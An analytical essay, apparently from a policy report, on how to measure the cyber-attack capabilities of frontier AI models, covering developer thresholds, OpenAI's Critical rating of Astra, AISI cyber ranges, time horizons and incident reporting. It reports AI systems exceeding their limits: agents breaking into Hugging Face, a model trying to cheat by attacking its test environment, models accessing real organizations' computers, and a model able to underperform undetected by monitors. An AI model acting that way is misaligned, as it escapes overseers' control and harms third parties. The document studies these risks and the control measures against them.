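The measures probably interact. BlueKeep had reach and could have spread by itself, but it lacked a reliable exploit and, as far as anyone knows, an attacker who wanted to cause widespread damage. So exploit success could be a poor predictor on its own but still matter greatly for the few flaws that have reach and can spread.

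### Whether so few events can test anything

Catastrophic cyber events are probably too rare to validate any of these measures. Johansmeyer's list has six from the last decade. At that rate, the chance of 11 or more in a decade is about 4%, so a count that high would suggest the rate had risen. But if AI doubled the rate to 12 per decade, the chance of seeing 11 or more would still be only about 65%, and about one time in three the count would be too low to reveal the change. Testing eight measures against the same six events would not show which ones work, since at least one would probably seem to work by luck.

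Researchers can use smaller events to test the idea that automatic spread leads to extreme losses by multiplying victims. If it does, it should also multiply victims in events that cost $10 million. Henderson and colleagues found more than 150 multi-victim events in five years, enough to detect a large effect. Researchers could record which systems each new flaw exposes and whether attackers can automate the attack, fit a model to the flaws from one period, and use it to predict the number of victims in the next.

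Passing such a test would be real evidence, but the largest events could still behave differently. A company that loses its cloud provider for a day may be able to switch to another, but not if every company needs to switch at once. Companies may also react faster to a worldwide attack than to a small one, which would make the largest losses smaller than the trend predicts.

Smaller events are least informative about attackers' intent. Most come from criminals who want victims able to pay, so a model could predict these events well for years without including any attacker like the makers of NotPetya. The BIS, a bank for central banks, says it is not yet clear whether the new AI models will help or harm cyber resilience overall.

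## What AI developers and governments measure

AI developers have to decide whether a model is dangerous before it has caused any losses. Several have therefore specified which abilities would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each described the cyber abilities that worry them, and none of these descriptions depends on how many vulnerabilities a model has found.

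### Where the companies draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes an obstacle to scaling up cyberattacks. It might do so by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. A hardened system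 is one whose owner has added defenses and closed off the easy ways in. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold. They listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, and described the concern as a model that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 did have a threshold, which a model would reach if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. These documents predate Mythos Preview.

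| | Discovery | Working exploits | Hardened targets | Autonomy | Help to unskilled attackers | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | One route | One route | Reasonably hardened, on one route | Yes | Not mentioned | Larger operations, no amount of harm |
| OpenAI, Critical through exploits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | No amount |
| OpenAI, Critical through whole attacks | Not required | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | No amount |
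| Anthropic, 2025 | As an example | As an example | Not mentioned | Automation or assistance | Not singled out | Destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not required | Covered, but not singled out | Severe |

Of these definitions, OpenAI's comes closest to using a count, but its word "many" refers to the systems a model can break, and OpenAI attaches no number to it. A model might qualify by writing exploits for a dozen well-defended products, but finding 10,000 flaws in hobby projects would not be enough.

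Google DeepMind's threshold is closest to what the public cares about because it concerns added harm. It is also the hardest to test, since that harm depends on how many attackers use the model and how well defenders respond. OpenAI can test directly for a working exploit but has to assume that the exploit would lead to harm.

The companies and the law also define catastrophe differently. OpenAI's framework is aimed at harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, far above the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in California's law. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

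### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the two most relevant tests, both on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system, and let it divide the work among up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox, but the experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the released product's defenses. Astra needed 12 more hours to make the exploit work on the official version.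 In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours. A bug count would have added only a few flaws for these results, without showing how much access they gave.

The security firm Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests unless Irregular's "fully hardened" is a stricter standard than OpenAI's "hardened". Irregular may also have given the model less time.

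The rating is therefore a judgment, particularly on whether a browser, an operating system and Irregular's targets amount to "many" systems. OpenAI had good reason to lean toward the higher rating, because a rating that was too low could have let criminals use the model to attack important systems, while one that was too high would have meant some delay and extra safeguards.

The tests behind the ratings also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to assess High capability because its models were scoring too close to the maximum. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort, so this test could not show whether the next model is better. OpenAI also suspects that memory inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that instead.

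OpenAI released Astra on September 3 despite its Critical rating, after deciding that the safeguards were strong enough, and limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI based that decision on measures other than the rating. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests written to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI has further filters behind the model and can ban accounts, so the real chance should be lower, but the refusal rate alone does not show how much lower.

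### Skill and control

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. At the time, no OpenAI model had a Critical rating, the top threshold, so the system responsible was either rated below Critical or not yet rated. Astra was not involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. Most of OpenAI's framework dates from December 2023, and the company now plans to revise it.

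OpenAI has since added measures of how well it can control a model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target for monitoring software to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they have to pause the work. An hour is short compared with the weeks that companies take to patch, but the Hugging Face break-in reportedly involved thousands of actions by the agents.

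In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research systems must stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

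Measures of skill and of behavior can rank two models in opposite orders. After the break-in, OpenAI built a simulated test with nearly impossible tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra is the better hacker, but in this test it was less likely to attack something it shouldn't. That result is not evidence that Astra is safer when a criminal tells it what to attack.

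### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Governments test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a complete attack. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

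In the first published tests of Mythos Preview, the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Mosk notes that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

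Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as the one between three and six could appear about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because earlier models had never finished it.

In a long attack, a small change in the success rate at each step has a large effect on how often a model completes the whole attack. If the steps of a 32-step attack were equally hard and independent, a model that completed it 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.3). Raising that to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. A benchmark that tested single steps would show a gain of only about two percentage points, which could easily be overlooked.

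AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the same arithmetic applies to them. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, the attacker would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time (0.95³²), so a 30% completion rate would fall to about 6%. AISI drew a limited conclusion from the first result. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes its statement that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once somebody had gained access to the network.

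Irregular tested Astra on 22 shorter challenges. The model succeeded every time at exploiting vulnerabilities and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evasion, which gives some idea of how much harder it is to stay hidden. These challenges can't replace tests on a range with a live security team, which would change its defenses during an attack.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

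A time horizon describes a model by the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Researchers time people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to the model, and fit a curve such as:

- Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b), where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours. If its user needs it to succeed 80% of the time, the longest suitable task is only about an hour and 40 minutes.

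Horizons have grown quickly. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group METR that the horizon for general software tasks doubles about every seven months. For cyber tasks, Tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that in February 2026 AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7. This revision raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, they also exhausted AISI's tests, which makes forecasts less reliable. If a model completes nearly every task, researchers know that its horizon is long but not how long.

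Human working time is also an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model. A model can search a large program in an hour when a person might need weeks to read it, but it can get stuck on something a person would settle with a phone call. The 50% standard is arbitrary for attackers as well. A gang that can try 100 companies may accept a 10% success rate, but a spy with one chance at a closely watched ministry would want much better odds.

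The choice between a time horizon and a percentage score can reverse a policy conclusion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that spends a fixed amount on computing with one whose spending grows exponentially. Better chips and methods improve both developers' models. The paper proves that on any score with an upper limit, such as a percentage, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing because both developers approach the same limit. On a measure with no limit, such as a time horizon, the gap can last forever or keep growing.

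Suppose a cheap model's score on a set of attacks rises from 60% to 95% while an expensive model's rises from 90% to 99%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to four. Over the same period, the cheap model's time horizon might rise from two hours to eight and the expensive model's from eight hours to 64, widening the gap from six hours to 56. The percentage is the better guide if the worry is an attack on an ordinary hospital, which takes only a certain level of skill, and regulators should expect many people to have that skill before long. The time horizon matters more if the worst harm requires breaking into ever harder targets, since only a few companies' models could do that.

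### How the tests can mislead

Range tests come closer to real attacks than bug totals do, because a model has to find weaknesses, exploit them and combine them to finish a test, while a bug total covers only the finding. But Siddik reviewed the main benchmarks and concludes that "they do not estimate real-world autonomous cyber risk". Siddik also warns against merging them with time horizons into a single trend, because they use different tasks, tools and definitions of success.

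Some of the omissions make models look more dangerous than they are. The designers of a cyber range make sure that an attack on it can succeed, which is not true of every company's network, and they may start the model inside the range. Nobody is watching for intruders, and a failed attempt has no consequences for the model.

Other omissions make models look safer than they are. A test gives the model a fixed target, but a criminal can choose the weakest of thousands. At the 6% success rate in the example with a security team, an attacker who tried 1,000 similar companies would break into about 60. Criminals can also step in when the model gets stuck, or spend more on computing than the testers did.

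A model may also perform worse in a test than it could. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. OpenAI found that Astra could follow instructions to do badly without its monitors detecting it. That does not show that Astra has ever underperformed without being told to, but it makes a low score less reassuring.

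None of these tests measures whether anyone wants to attack or who the target would be. Harm has occurred even when nobody intended an attack. Siddik describes three incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, in which models took part in hacking exercises run by another company. The instructions described an offline simulation, but the systems were connected to the internet, and the models accessed real organizations' computers. These incidents are evidence that real defenses sometimes fail against AI agents. Neither Anthropic's account nor OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in shows how often defenses fail.

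### Reporting rules and the missing data

Better data on harm would have to come from incident reports. California's Senate Bill 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving their model, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company follows both sets of rules.

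California's rules will provide little information about ordinary attacks. The state defines a critical safety incident as injury or death from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A gang's use of a model to steal $10 million would not qualify. The law could therefore help confirm that a catastrophe has happened, but it would provide few of the smaller cases that researchers need to predict one.

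The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more useful for tracking vulnerabilities. Its reporting rules, which apply from September 11, 2026, require makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix. If the authorities publish enough of these reports, they could form a more complete record than the KEV catalogs, though they would also count exploited flaws rather than victims.

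Public databases of AI incidents are even weaker measures. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from news articles, records a product launch. The number of entries is therefore not a count of harmful events.

Reports of successful attacks also need some record of failed ones. Suppose companies report 40 AI-assisted break-ins in January and 80 in June. If attackers made 4,000 attempts in January and 16,000 in June, the success rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, so defenses improved even though break-ins doubled. No reporting rule described here covers failed attempts, although security companies see many of them.

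Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. The AI developer may be able to tell by searching its records of what users asked the model to do, but it does not know what the attack cost the victim. Matching victims' losses to developers' records would give researchers a loss, a method and a model for the same event. This would not work for attacks with open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, because an attacker can run those on a private computer and leave no record with the developer.
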